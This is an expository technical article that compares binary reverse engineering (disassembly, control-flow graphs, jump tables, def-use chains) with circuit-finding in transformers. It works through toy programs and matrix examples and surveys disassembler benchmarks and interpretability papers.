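# Tracing control flow and data flow in binaries, compared with finding circuits in neural networks

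## Machine code and transformers as things to reverse-engineer

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished artefact works by studying it without its designer's plans. In computing, the term usually refers to compiled software. Programmers write source code, a compiler translates it into machine code (the numeric instructions that a processor executes), and vendors ship only the machine code, in a file called a binary. Security researchers analyse binaries to find vulnerabilities, study malware and check components whose source they cannot see. Much of this work consists of tracing which instructions can follow which (control flow) and where each value comes from and goes (data flow).

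Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, attempts something similar with trained neural networks, especially transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers look for the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, and they call a subgraph of parts that accounts for one behaviour a circuit. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their aim to a programmer's attempt to turn complicated binaries back into readable source code. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still uses the comparison to define the field, but adds that most current research addresses only fragments of the goal.

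### What a stripped binary contains

A processor works on registers, a small set of named slots that hold one number each, and on memory, a long array of bytes with numeric addresses. An instruction may do arithmetic on registers, copy a value between a register and memory, or jump, making execution continue somewhere other than at the next instruction. A conditional jump does this only if a test succeeds. Some jumps take their destination from a register, so the destination is a number the program computes while it runs.

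The following program, P, has the same ingredients on a very small scale:

```
(1) r1 = input0
(2) r2 = input1
(3) r4 = r2 * 2
(4) r3 = 0
(5) if r1 <= 3 go to (7)
(6) r3 = r4
(7) r5 = r1 + r2
(8) output r3
```

On inputs (5, 7) the test at line 5 fails, line 6 copies 14 into r3, and P outputs 14. On inputs (2, 7) the test succeeds, execution jumps over line 6, and P outputs 0. On every run, line 7 computes a sum that no later line uses.

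A programmer could have written P as an if-statement that doubles the second input when the first exceeds 3, or as a single conditional expression, and a compiler could turn both into the same eight lines. *REFORGE* (2026), a paper on naming the functions in decompiled code, points out that compilation in general is many-to-one, so a binary is not guaranteed to have a unique correct source. An optimising compiler also copies the bodies of small functions into their callers, merges identical code and reorders computation. Vendors then commonly strip the binary, which deletes the table of internal function names. A decompiler, which turns machine code back into C-like text, therefore has to make names up. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) gives `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1` as typical examples.

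Compilation also removes the source variables. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recovering data types, lists three places where a variable may end up: a register, an offset on the stack (the region of memory for a function's local data), or an address elsewhere in memory. An optimising compiler also reuses registers, so a register that holds a memory address may hold an ordinary number a few lines later. The survey's running example has a structure called Point with two integer fields, x and y. The source line that sets y to 4 becomes `movl $4, 4(%rax)`, an instruction to store 4 at the location four bytes past the address in register rax. Nothing in the instruction distinguishes a structure field from an array element or an arbitrary stack slot, and the decompiler of IDA Pro, a standard commercial tool, splits Point into two unrelated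 variables.

Even the list of instructions in a binary is uncertain. In an example from *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026), the compiler emitted the byte 2A as data and the next byte, C3, as an instruction to return from a function. The code just before these bytes loads the address of C3 into a register and jumps there. A disassembler that reads the bytes in order decodes 2A C3 as one instruction, so it reports a subtraction that never happens and misses the return. Telling instructions from data is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets it right for every binary, and so are finding function boundaries and resolving computed jumps. The compiler has this information at build time, so the paper proposes including a compact record of it in the binary.

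### What a transformer contains

A transformer is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are learned in training. Later interpretability work has largely kept the way Elhage and colleagues describe its parts.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector begins the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

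Layers come in two alternating kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. A head computes a value vector there, $v_j = W_V x_j$, then mixes the values from different positions into a result for position $i$:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. To get them, the head multiplies a query vector $W_Q x_i$ with a key vector $W_K x_j$ for each position $j$ up to $i$, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ thus settle where the head copies from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies and how that lands in the stream.

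The other kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a vector scaled by the result back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

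Unlike an analyst of a binary, an analyst of a transformer with open weights can therefore tell code from data and knows the order of operations from the start. The difficulty is in interpreting the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, so their outputs can't each have a separate dimension. The individual dimensions also have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

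### Static, dynamic and sound analysis

Program analysts divide their methods into two families, which *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) compares. Static analysis means examining the code without executing it and reasoning about all the behaviour that might arise. It has to simplify, because it cannot keep track of every possible state of memory. Dynamic analysis means executing the program and observing particular runs. This gives exact values and paths, but only for the chosen inputs.

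A static analysis is sound if its results hold on every possible run. A sound analysis of dependence therefore never misses a real dependence, though it may report false ones. Soundness usually makes the results less precise. In Ernst's example, a function returns the absolute value of its argument, but the analysis reports only that the result is non-negative. For program P, a sound static analysis has to allow for both outcomes of the test at line 5, so it reports that the output may be 0 or twice the second input. An analyst who ran P on (2, 7), (1, 9) and (3, 4) would see 0 every time and might conclude that the second input never matters. As Ernst warns, it can be hard in dynamic analysis to tell a property of the program from a property of the test inputs.

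Smaragdakis observed in a 2016 talk that people typically call a static analysis "sound" when it catches all bugs, but a dynamic one "sound" when it warns only of true bugs. Full soundness in the static sense is rarer than the literature suggests. Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately makes unsound choices. A JavaScript analyser may assume that `eval`, which runs arbitrary text as code, does nothing. Assuming that `eval` could do anything would be sound, but it would overwhelm the user with false reports. They proposed the word "soundy" for tools that over-approximate most of a language and knowingly ignore a few well-identified features.

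Neural networks can also be analyzed statically or dynamically. Static analysis studies the weights alone, while dynamic analysis runs the model on prompts and records or alters its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no means of running it. The paper compares this task to reading a program and contrasts it with established circuit methods, which need access to internal states or activations from actual runs. Ernst's caveat applies to results from such runs, so a circuit that researchers find on one set of prompts may partly reflect those prompts.

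### Olah's table of correspondences

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, worked the comparison out in an informal essay of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He calls it "quite a deep analogy" and lays it out in a table:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
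| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction |

The parameters are in the same row as the binary because each one describes how earlier activations affect later ones, much as an instruction describes how earlier contents of memory affect later contents. A feature direction is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as the presence of a car in an image.

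Olah uses the table to argue that it is possible to reverse-engineer a neural network. The volume of a network's input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could understand the network by surveying its responses. Programs also have enormous input spaces, but people can understand them because the code is a finite description that doesn't grow in that way. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are large too, and reverse engineers often eventually understand them.

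Olah's second argument concerns variables. A statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, and a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables before asking what each one represents. The corresponding step for networks is to divide the activations into parts that can be understood separately. He thinks this is the central task, more important even than finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't break into variables "terrifying".

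The fit is worst in this last row, as he acknowledges. Processors have operations that act on bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related bits together. The nonlinear functions in a network often similarly encourage a feature to line up with a single neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Nothing comparable encourages features to line up with single dimensions of the residual stream, which the heads and layers all use to communicate, because any rotation of it would work equally well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still finds it "not obvious how best to decompose neural networks". The latter splits the parameters, which are in the same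 row as the binary, instead of the activations. It argues that activation-based methods make it hard to know which edit to the parameters would produce a precise change in behaviour, or what the network will do on inputs of a different kind.

### How reverse engineers work

Six months after Olah's essay, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and another of Elhage's co-authors, published *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse-engineering software and hardware. Nanda was most surprised that full decompilation is rarely the goal. Binaries range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and an expert tries to translate as few instructions as possible, guessing what the program must be doing and then looking for evidence that would confirm or refute the guess.

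Analysts can get evidence from motifs, which are patterns that occur only in certain settings. For example, a block of floating-point multiplications is unusual in most software, so if the code that handles input images calls such a block, the block is very likely decompressing them. Analysts can also use a debugger. If a program shows a pop-up when the user types a wrong serial number, the analyst can set a breakpoint, a marker that halts execution, at every place that can create a pop-up. The analyst then types a wrong number, sees which breakpoint triggers, and reads the chain of function calls that led there.

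Nanda took from this a plan for networks: study a behaviour in toy models, distil its characteristic pattern, and scan larger models for the same pattern. He also recorded a difference described in the notes as a big disanalogy. Software mostly represents its inputs in standard ways that an analyst already knows, whereas much of the work on a network is finding the representations. Yona advises thinking as the programmer would have thought, but nobody wrote the algorithm inside a trained network, so there is no programmer's intention to guess at and no build-time record of the kind that Engel and colleagues want to preserve. Nanda's hopes have since become more modest, closer to those of reverse engineers. According to the summary of an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025, he had given up hoping to fully reverse-engineer AI models.

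In the call, Yona also described the step from binary to assembly as easy, but according to Engel and colleagues, current tools do not reliably disassemble even harmless, compiler-made binaries. Yona's description also leaves out how much of the work is automated. Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, made this point in a reply to the notes, collected on the forum LessWrong under *All of Florian Magin's Comments + Replies*. Before a human looks at a large binary, tools such as IDA and Ghidra spend up to several hours building graphs of its control flow and data flow. Later steps search these graphs for patterns to replace with larger conceptual units. For example, they might identify a complicated sequence of optimised instructions as a routine that copies a string.

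Magin suspected that at some point in this pipeline the program is about as abstract as a neural network drawn as a computational graph. The later steps might then carry over to networks fairly well, and the earlier ones much less. He suggested induction heads as a possible first example of a pattern that one could fold into a single unit, though he said he had not looked into them closely. Elhage and colleagues had used these attention heads to explain how small models learn from their context. Yona agreed that the graph is probably the most critical step.

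The suggestion is plausible, with one reservation. Nearly everything that Engel and colleagues find undecidable belongs to the stage before the graph is built, and someone analyzing a transformer can skip that stage because the architecture already specifies which component feeds which. But a transformer's graph is also far less informative than the one that is so hard to recover by disassembly. Every layer adds to the same stream and every later layer reads from it, so at the level of whole components almost everything connects to everything after it.

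### A branch and a gate

Olah's table has no row for jumps. A smooth counterpart of program P shows what is missing. Let

$$G(x_0, x_1) = \sigma(10(x_0 - 3.5)) \cdot 2x_1$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a function that rises from near 0 for very negative $z$ to near 1 for very positive $z$. On inputs (5, 7) the sigmoid is within a millionth of 1 and G gives almost 14. On (2, 7) it is about 0.0000003 and G gives about 0.000004. Closer to the threshold the match with P is looser: a first input of 4 gives 13.9 where P gives 14, and a first input of 3 gives 0.09 where P gives 0.

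In this arrangement, called gating, one quantity scales how much of another passes through. Attention heads do this all the time. For example, a head might be able to attend to only two positions, with scores $10(x_0 - 3.5)$ and 0 and values $2x_1$ and 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight equal to the sigmoid of the first score minus the second, so the head outputs exactly G.

P and G agree closely on most whole-number inputs, but they give an analyst different evidence. On (2, 7), P computes the doubled value at line 3 but never uses it, because execution skips line 6. A trace of the run, which lists the instructions that executed, therefore omits line 6. G doubles the second number, computes the sigmoid and multiplies the two on every input, so its traces for (2, 7) and (5, 7) list the same operations. The breakpoint trick from Yona's call works because the code for the pop-up runs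 only when the serial number is wrong, but a breakpoint on an attention head would trigger on every prompt.

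## Recovering the control-flow graph of a binary

A control-flow graph maps the routes that execution can take through a program. Its nodes are basic blocks, sequences of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. Its edges are the possible transfers of execution between blocks. Unless the program crashes, a processor that starts a block finishes it, so an analyst can treat the block as one unit and concentrate on the edges.

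### From bytes to basic blocks

The first step is to decode the bytes into instructions, and there are two standard strategies. Linear sweep starts at the beginning of a code region and decodes one instruction after another until the end. When the bytes don't form a valid instruction, a simple tool such as GNU's objdump skips a byte and tries again. Recursive traversal, also called recursive descent, starts at an address known to hold code, such as the program's entry point, and follows the control flow from there. After an ordinary instruction it decodes the next one, after an unconditional jump it decodes the destination, and after a conditional jump it decodes both.

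Linear sweep reaches nearly all the code but also decodes any data in between as if it were code. Recursive traversal seldom confuses the two, but it can't find code that the program reaches only through computed jumps. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured both problems in *SoK*. They read the source code of nine open-source disassemblers and ran them, along with two commercial ones, on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries. For the Linux binaries, they modified compilers to record the right answers. On average, objdump, which uses linear sweep, found at least 99.9% of the instructions at every optimisation setting. But on OpenSSL, a cryptography library with a lot of data in its hand-written assembly files, about 15% of the instructions it reported were not real. Recursive traversal by itself missed 49% of the code on average. Tools that use it therefore search the gaps for byte patterns that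 typically open a function, and resume from wherever they find one. This recovered about 32% more code, but some of the guesses were wrong.

The second step is to cut the instructions into blocks. A new block begins at the first instruction, at the destination of every jump, and immediately after every jump. In program P from the previous section, this puts cuts before line 6, which follows the conditional jump, and before line 7, which is its destination:

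```
          [ lines 1 to 5 ]
            |          |
      r1 > 3|          |r1 <= 3
            v          |
        [ line 6 ]     |
            |          |
            v          v
          [ lines 7 to 8 ]
```

The graph has three blocks, three edges and two paths from top to bottom. All three edges are direct, meaning an analyst can read the destination from the instruction or, for a fall-through edge, from the instruction's position.

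Function calls are a little harder because some never return. A call normally returns to the instruction after it, so most disassemblers continue decoding there. But a function such as `exit` ends the program, and the bytes after a call to it may be data or the start of another function. A tool that doesn't recognise such a function adds a false edge to those bytes and decodes them. Pang and colleagues attribute 65% of the false instructions in Ghidra's output to this mistake.

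### Working out a jump table

The third step is to resolve indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. Compilers produce many of them from `switch` statements, which choose among several pieces of code according to a number. Testing the cases one by one would be slow, so the compiler often stores the addresses of the cases in a table and uses the number as an index. In the notation of program P, with addresses in place of line numbers, the result might be:

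```
(10) r1 = input0
(11) if r1 > 3 go to (40)
(12) r2 = memory[1000 + 4 * r1]
(13) go to r2
```

Suppose that r1 can't be negative and that each table entry takes four bytes. An analyst works backward from the jump. Instruction 12 sets r2 by reading memory at a constant plus a multiple of a register, which indicates a jump table that starts at address 1000 and is indexed by r1. Instruction 11 is the bounds check. Execution reaches 12 only when the check fails, so r1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the entries are at 1000, 1004, 1008 and 1012. If these hold 20, 26, 20 and 34, the jump has three distinct destinations, and the analyst adds an edge to each. The analyst also adds a direct edge from the check to 40, the default case.

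The bounds check matters because nothing in memory marks the end of the table. If the next four bytes, at 1016, contain the number 29, a tool that reads one entry too many will add an edge to address 29, which may be in the middle of an instruction.

Disassemblers automate this reasoning in different ways. Radare2 looks for a comparison or subtraction in the block just before the jump and takes its constant as the bound. Dyninst follows the index backward through up to 50 assignments, collecting limits on its value. Angr applies value-set analysis, which computes the set of numbers that each register and memory location might hold. To save time, its public version looks back through at most three levels of blocks. When Pang and colleagues raised this limit to ten, angr found the index bound in 19.8% more jump tables. In a sample of the tables that Ghidra missed, it missed 63% because its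 range analysis ignored subtraction instructions.

Once the analysis resolves a jump table, it decodes the code at each destination. That code may contain more jump tables, so the analysis repeats these steps until it finds no new code.

### Why some edges will always be wrong

Resolving computed jumps is undecidable. Given any program Q, we can build a new program that runs Q and then jumps to an address held in a register. The new program reaches that jump only if Q finishes, so an algorithm that always listed the jump's exact destinations would tell us whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. His proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so checking them all is possible in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice.

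A tool must therefore miss some edges, report some false ones, or do both. If a disassembler missed the edge from line 5 to line 7 of program P, line 6 would seem to execute every time, and an analyst would conclude that P always outputs twice its second input. If the disassembler reported a false edge to line 8 from a jump in some unrelated function, the analyst would have to consider that P might output whatever that function had left in r3.

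Whether missing edges or false edges do more harm depends on what the graph is for. *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers recompilation, which translates a binary into a new executable. If the graph lacks an edge, the new program runs correctly until execution reaches that edge and then fails. Missing edges are also worse for control-flow integrity, a defence that blocks any transfer outside the graph. A missing edge makes it block legitimate behaviour, while a false edge only permits an extra transfer that an attacker could use. *iResolveX* (Santra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that false edges make it harder to tell whether one piece of code can reach another. They also hinder symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with unknowns in place of concrete inputs.

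### How well the standard tools do

Precision is the percentage of a tool's reported items that are true, and recall is the percentage of true items that the tool finds. The following figures from Pang and colleagues are for binaries compiled at optimisation level O2, with precision first and recall second. They did not report Windows results for Dyninst.

| Tool and system | Edges within functions | Jump tables |
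|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, Linux | 99.89 / 89.61 | 97.46 / 97.55 |
| Dyninst, Linux | 98.61 / 92.41 | 99.87 / 99.05 |
| angr, Linux | 94.88 / 94.95 | 89.21 / 70.07 |
| Ghidra, Windows | 96.58 / 83.80 | 72.89 / 94.62 |
| angr, Windows | 95.72 / 96.13 | 99.99 / 59.71 |

Angr has the highest recall for edges even though it resolves the fewest jump tables, probably because most missed edges belong to code that a tool never decoded, and angr runs a linear sweep over the gaps that recursive traversal leaves. A jump table lowers recall if the tool finds no destinations for it and lowers precision if the tool finds the wrong ones. On Windows, Ghidra got roughly one in four of its resolved tables wrong.

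These results come from 2019-era versions of Ghidra and angr and a 2017 version of Dyninst, run on unobfuscated binaries. They are best read as showing which steps are difficult, and indirect calls were clearly the hardest. Angr resolved only 43 of them in the whole collection. Ghidra reported destinations for 88,078, but it gave a single destination for all except 131, and Pang and colleagues describe its sets of destinations as incomplete.

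### Indirect calls

An indirect call runs a function whose address the program has computed or stored. For example, a sorting routine can take the address of a comparison function as an argument and call it to compare pairs of items. Such a call has no table beside it and no bounds check to give the number of possible targets. The comparison function's address may have come from a distant part of the program through several memory locations.

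One approach is to match signatures. If a call site prepares two arguments, a function that reads four is an unlikely destination. The other is points-to analysis, which tracks where each address could end up. BPA makes this practical by dividing memory into blocks, ideally one per variable or data structure, and treating all locations within a block as the same. It guesses where each block begins and ends using hand-written rules.

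*DISA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to find the boundaries instead. The network made the blocks 18.5% more precise, but it reduced the average number of possible destinations per indirect call by only 4.4%. *DISA* also ran BPA with the true boundaries, taken from debugging information, and the result was only slightly better. Further improving the boundaries would therefore remove few more false destinations, and most of them must come from elsewhere in the method.

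Santra and colleagues' system, iResolveX, prunes the candidate targets that BPA produces. A small neural network scores how well each candidate fits the call site, using features such as the number of arguments and the registers involved. The network learns from direct calls, where the instruction contains the target, so it needs no labelled indirect calls. The system then traces backward from selected call sites, across function boundaries, and raises or lowers the scores according to the evidence it finds in code and memory. The full procedure removed 44.3% of BPA's candidates and lowered recall from 98.2% to 97.8%.

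The paper describes BPA as sound, but a sound analysis would have a recall of 100%, not 98.2%. BPA assumes that arithmetic on an address never moves it out of its memory block, and it guesses where blocks end, so it may be another "soundy" analysis.

iResolveX doesn't commit to one graph. It attaches a confidence score to each indirect edge and lets the user set a threshold, low for control-flow integrity and high for symbolic execution. At a setting that balances precision against recall, it prunes far more candidates, but recall drops to between 82% and 89%.

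Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, predict all indirect transfers with a single learned model. Of the indirect transfers they observed in running programs, 34.2% were indirect calls, 15.0% were jumps through jump tables, and 3.3% were indirect tail calls, in which a function ends by jumping to another. The remaining 47.5% were ordinary returns, which count as indirect because the processor reads the return address from memory.

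Their model is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes in a graph of the program's code and data. Such networks perform poorly when the evidence for an edge is many steps away, such as at the point where the program first stored a function's address. Liu and colleagues therefore added two hub nodes, one for code and one for data, that connect distant nodes by a short path. The hubs raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 9.13 points on long-range cases, and the full model outperformed earlier ones by more than 13 points on long-range indirect calls.

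Liu and colleagues also found that at least one earlier result was inflated. Programs often share library code, so the same functions can appear in both the training and test data. When they separated the software packages and removed duplicates from the dataset behind Callee, a well-known predictor, Callee's F1 fell from 94.6% to 90.92%. This modest drop is large enough to affect comparisons between systems that differ by a few points.

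### Lifting every byte

Mirrorball, a recompiler by Huang and colleagues, avoids the guesswork by decoding from every byte of the executable sections and keeping every sequence that begins with a valid instruction. For the bytes 2A C3 from the previous section, it would keep both the false subtraction starting at 2A and the real return starting at C3. It replaces every computed jump with a lookup in a table of all the starting points it kept.

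Mirrorball tries decoding an instruction from every byte, so it misses none that a real run could execute. Decoding depends only on the bytes and the starting position, so Mirrorball gets the same instruction the processor would. This argument doesn't cover programs that write new code while running, and the prototype doesn't support multithreading or C++ exceptions.

Huang and colleagues tested Mirrorball on the 12 programs of SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite, and all 12 ran to completion with correct output. On average, the recompiled binaries had 49.6 times as many basic blocks as the originals and ran 3.74 times slower. Most of the extra blocks are code that no run can reach, and they may not be the main reason for the slowdown. Two of the programs made no indirect jumps or calls and still ran 1.89 and 5.13 times slower, which the researchers attribute to Mirrorball storing registers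 as variables in memory. They present the work as a negative result because a translator can be built without relying on guesses about control flow, but in this form it has too much overhead to deploy.

### The graph that a transformer comes with

Mirrorball's graph contains every edge that could exist, and so does the graph fixed by the architecture of a dense transformer (one in which every component computes on every input). OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which gives 158 nodes if we count the embedding, the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers and the final output. Each node takes input from every earlier node through the residual stream, for a total of 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

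The analyst doesn't need to discover any of these edges, and none is false in the way that most of Mirrorball's are. No run can take Mirrorball's false edges, so they have no effect on the output. In a transformer, every edge carries numbers on every prompt, although many of those numbers may make little difference. The analyst therefore has to find out which edges matter on a given input, and by how much.

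The edges in the graph of components show where data can go, so it isn't a control-flow graph either. For a prompt of fixed length, the control-flow graph of the forward pass (the computation from input tokens to logits) is one basic block with no branches, as it is for the function G in the previous section.

### Routing, early exit and generation

Some language models do have branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer (or each of some of them) consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, and it keeps the set $T(x)$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

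$$y = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $E_e$ is the function that expert $e$ computes and $g_e$ is a weight derived from its score. For this token, the hardware doesn't run the other experts.

A routed version of G has one expert that computes $2x_1$, with score $10(x_0 - 3.5)$, and another that always returns 0, with score 0. The router runs only the higher-scoring expert and multiplies its output by its softmax weight, calculated over both scores. On (5, 7) it picks the first expert and the output is almost 14, as before. On (2, 7) it picks the second, so the output is exactly 0 and the doubling never happens. A breakpoint on the first expert would now be informative, because it would trigger only when the first input exceeds 3.5. But the softmax weight still scales the chosen expert's output, so the layer contains a gate as well as a branch. With the second input at 7, the output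 jumps from 0 to about 7 as the first input crosses 3.5, then rises smoothly towards 14.

A router resembles a jump table whose size and contents the analyst already knows. The condition for each choice is also explicit. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the router's matrix for experts $a$ and $b$, then $a$ outranks $b$ whenever $(w_a - w_b) \cdot x > 0$. The condition's meaning in terms of the prompt is much less clear, because $x$ is computed by all the earlier layers, whereas line 5 of P tests a number that came straight from the input.

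Logging the selected experts gives the exact route a token took, but the number of possible routes is enormous. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 allows 28 combinations per layer, so a model with 32 such layers has about $2 \times 10^{46}$ possible routes for a single token. A route is also less informative than a list of the functions a program called. Programmers usually divide code into functions by purpose, whereas training often penalizes uneven use of experts, which can send similar tokens to different experts for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Each expert is also still an MLP whose neurons need interpreting.

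Early exit is closer to the conditional jump in P. After some layers, the model applies a test, such as whether its confidence in its current best guess for the next token is high enough. If the test succeeds, it skips the remaining layers and converts the stream to logits. A 32-layer model that can stop after any layer has only 32 routes per token, so an analyst can list them all. However, later tokens may run through more layers, which need keys and values that were never computed for this position. The implementation has to supply substitutes, for example by computing them from the stream at the exit. Skipping a layer for one token can therefore change the result for another.

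All generative language models, including dense ones, also have a loop around the forward pass. The model computes logits, a sampling procedure picks a token, and the program appends the token to the input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. In a control-flow graph, this is a very large block with one edge back to its own start and another leaving the loop.

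Choosing a token turns continuous logits into a discrete result. If two tokens have logits of 2.01 and 2.00, a procedure that always takes the highest will pick the first, but a tiny change inside the model could make it pick the second and change the text that follows. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce different texts even if nothing in the model changes, so an analyst who wants to replay a run has to record the tokens or fix the random seed. Once the tokens are recorded, each pass through the loop is an ordinary forward pass on a known input.

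## Def-use chains over registers and reads and writes to the residual stream

A control-flow graph shows which instructions can follow which, but not where their values come from. Analysts trace those values with def-use chains, which link the instruction that sets a value to each instruction that may read it. The nearest counterpart in a transformer connects a component that adds a vector to the residual stream with a later component that reads it.

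### Reaching definitions

An instruction that sets a register is a definition of that register, and an instruction that reads the register is a use. A definition reaches a point in the program if execution can get there from the definition without passing another definition of the same register.

Analysts compute this one basic block at a time. For a block B, gen(B) is the set of definitions in B that survive to its end, and kill(B) is the set of definitions elsewhere in the program that set the same registers. Two equations give the definitions that reach the start and the end of the block:

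$$\text{in}(B) = \bigcup_{A \to B} \text{out}(A)$$

$$\text{out}(B) = \text{gen}(B) \cup (\text{in}(B) \setminus \text{kill}(B))$$

The first equation merges the results from every block A that has an edge into B. It keeps a definition that arrives along any of these edges, so the analysis may report definitions that never reach B in practice, but it won't miss any that do as long as the graph is complete. In a loop, a block's output can feed back into its own input, so the analyst starts with empty sets and reapplies the equations until nothing changes. This always ends, because the sets only grow and a program has finitely many definitions.

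For program P, with definitions identified by line number, the result is:

| Block | gen | kill | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Line 6 | 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Lines 7 to 8 | 7 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

Matching each use with the definitions that reach it gives seven chains: 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 2 to 3, 2 to 7, 3 to 6, 4 to 8 and 6 to 8. No chain leaves line 7, so a compiler could delete that line. Line 8 has two incoming chains because both definitions of r3 reach it, although only one of them supplies the value on any single run. If the graph lacked the edge from line 5 to line 7, the chain from 4 to 8 would disappear.

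### Static single assignment

Many compilers and decompilers rewrite a program so that every name has exactly one definition. This is static single assignment form, or SSA. In P, only r3 needs new names:

```
(4) r3a = 0
(5) if r1 <= 3 go to (7)
(6) r3b = r4
(7) r3c = phi(r3a, r3b)
    r5 = r1 + r2
(8) output r3c
```

The phi function is notation that no processor executes. It equals r3a if execution arrived from line 5 and r3b if execution arrived from line 6. An analyst can now read the chains from the names. SSA also undoes register reuse, since an address and a number that shared a register get separate names.

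### Writing by addition

A transformer's forward pass is close to SSA form. Each component runs once at each token position and no control-flow paths join, so every output can have its own name without phi functions. Reads are more complicated, because a component that reads the residual stream receives the sum of everything written there so far, whereas line 8 of P receives a value from one definition.

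Elhage and colleagues separate this sum by using the fact that both the writes and the reads are linear. Suppose an earlier component multiplies a vector $a$ by its output matrix $W_O^1$ and adds the result to the stream. A later component begins by multiplying the stream by its input matrix $W_I^2$. If $z$ is everything else in the stream, the later component computes

$$W_I^2(z + W_O^1 a) = W_I^2 z + (W_I^2 W_O^1)\,a$$

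The product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ is a virtual weight, which acts like a direct connection between the two components, however many layers lie between them. In most transformers, a normalisation step rescales the stream before each read, so virtual weights are exact only up to a factor that depends on the input.

An attention head has separate input matrices for its query, key and value, so an earlier head can feed a later one in three ways, called Q-, K- and V-composition. Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of each connection from the weights alone. Write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for the matrix that describes what a head copies and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the matrix that gives its attention scores. The K-composition score of an earlier head $h_1$ with a later head $h_2$ is

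$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ in its place. The score lies between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues then subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

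### Two writers and one reader

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and starts at zero. Writer A adds $a \cdot (1, 2, 2)$, writer B adds $b \cdot (2, 1, -2)$, and a reader takes the dot product of the stream with $(2, 2, 1)$. The virtual weight from A to the reader is $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$, and the one from B is $4 + 2 - 2 = 4$, so the reader gets $8a + 4b$.

For single vectors like these, the composition score is the absolute value of the virtual weight divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. All three vectors have length 3, so A scores 8/9, or about 0.89, and B scores 4/9, or about 0.44. Two random directions in three dimensions score 0.5 on average. After subtracting this baseline, an analyst would see a strong connection from A and no notable connection from B.

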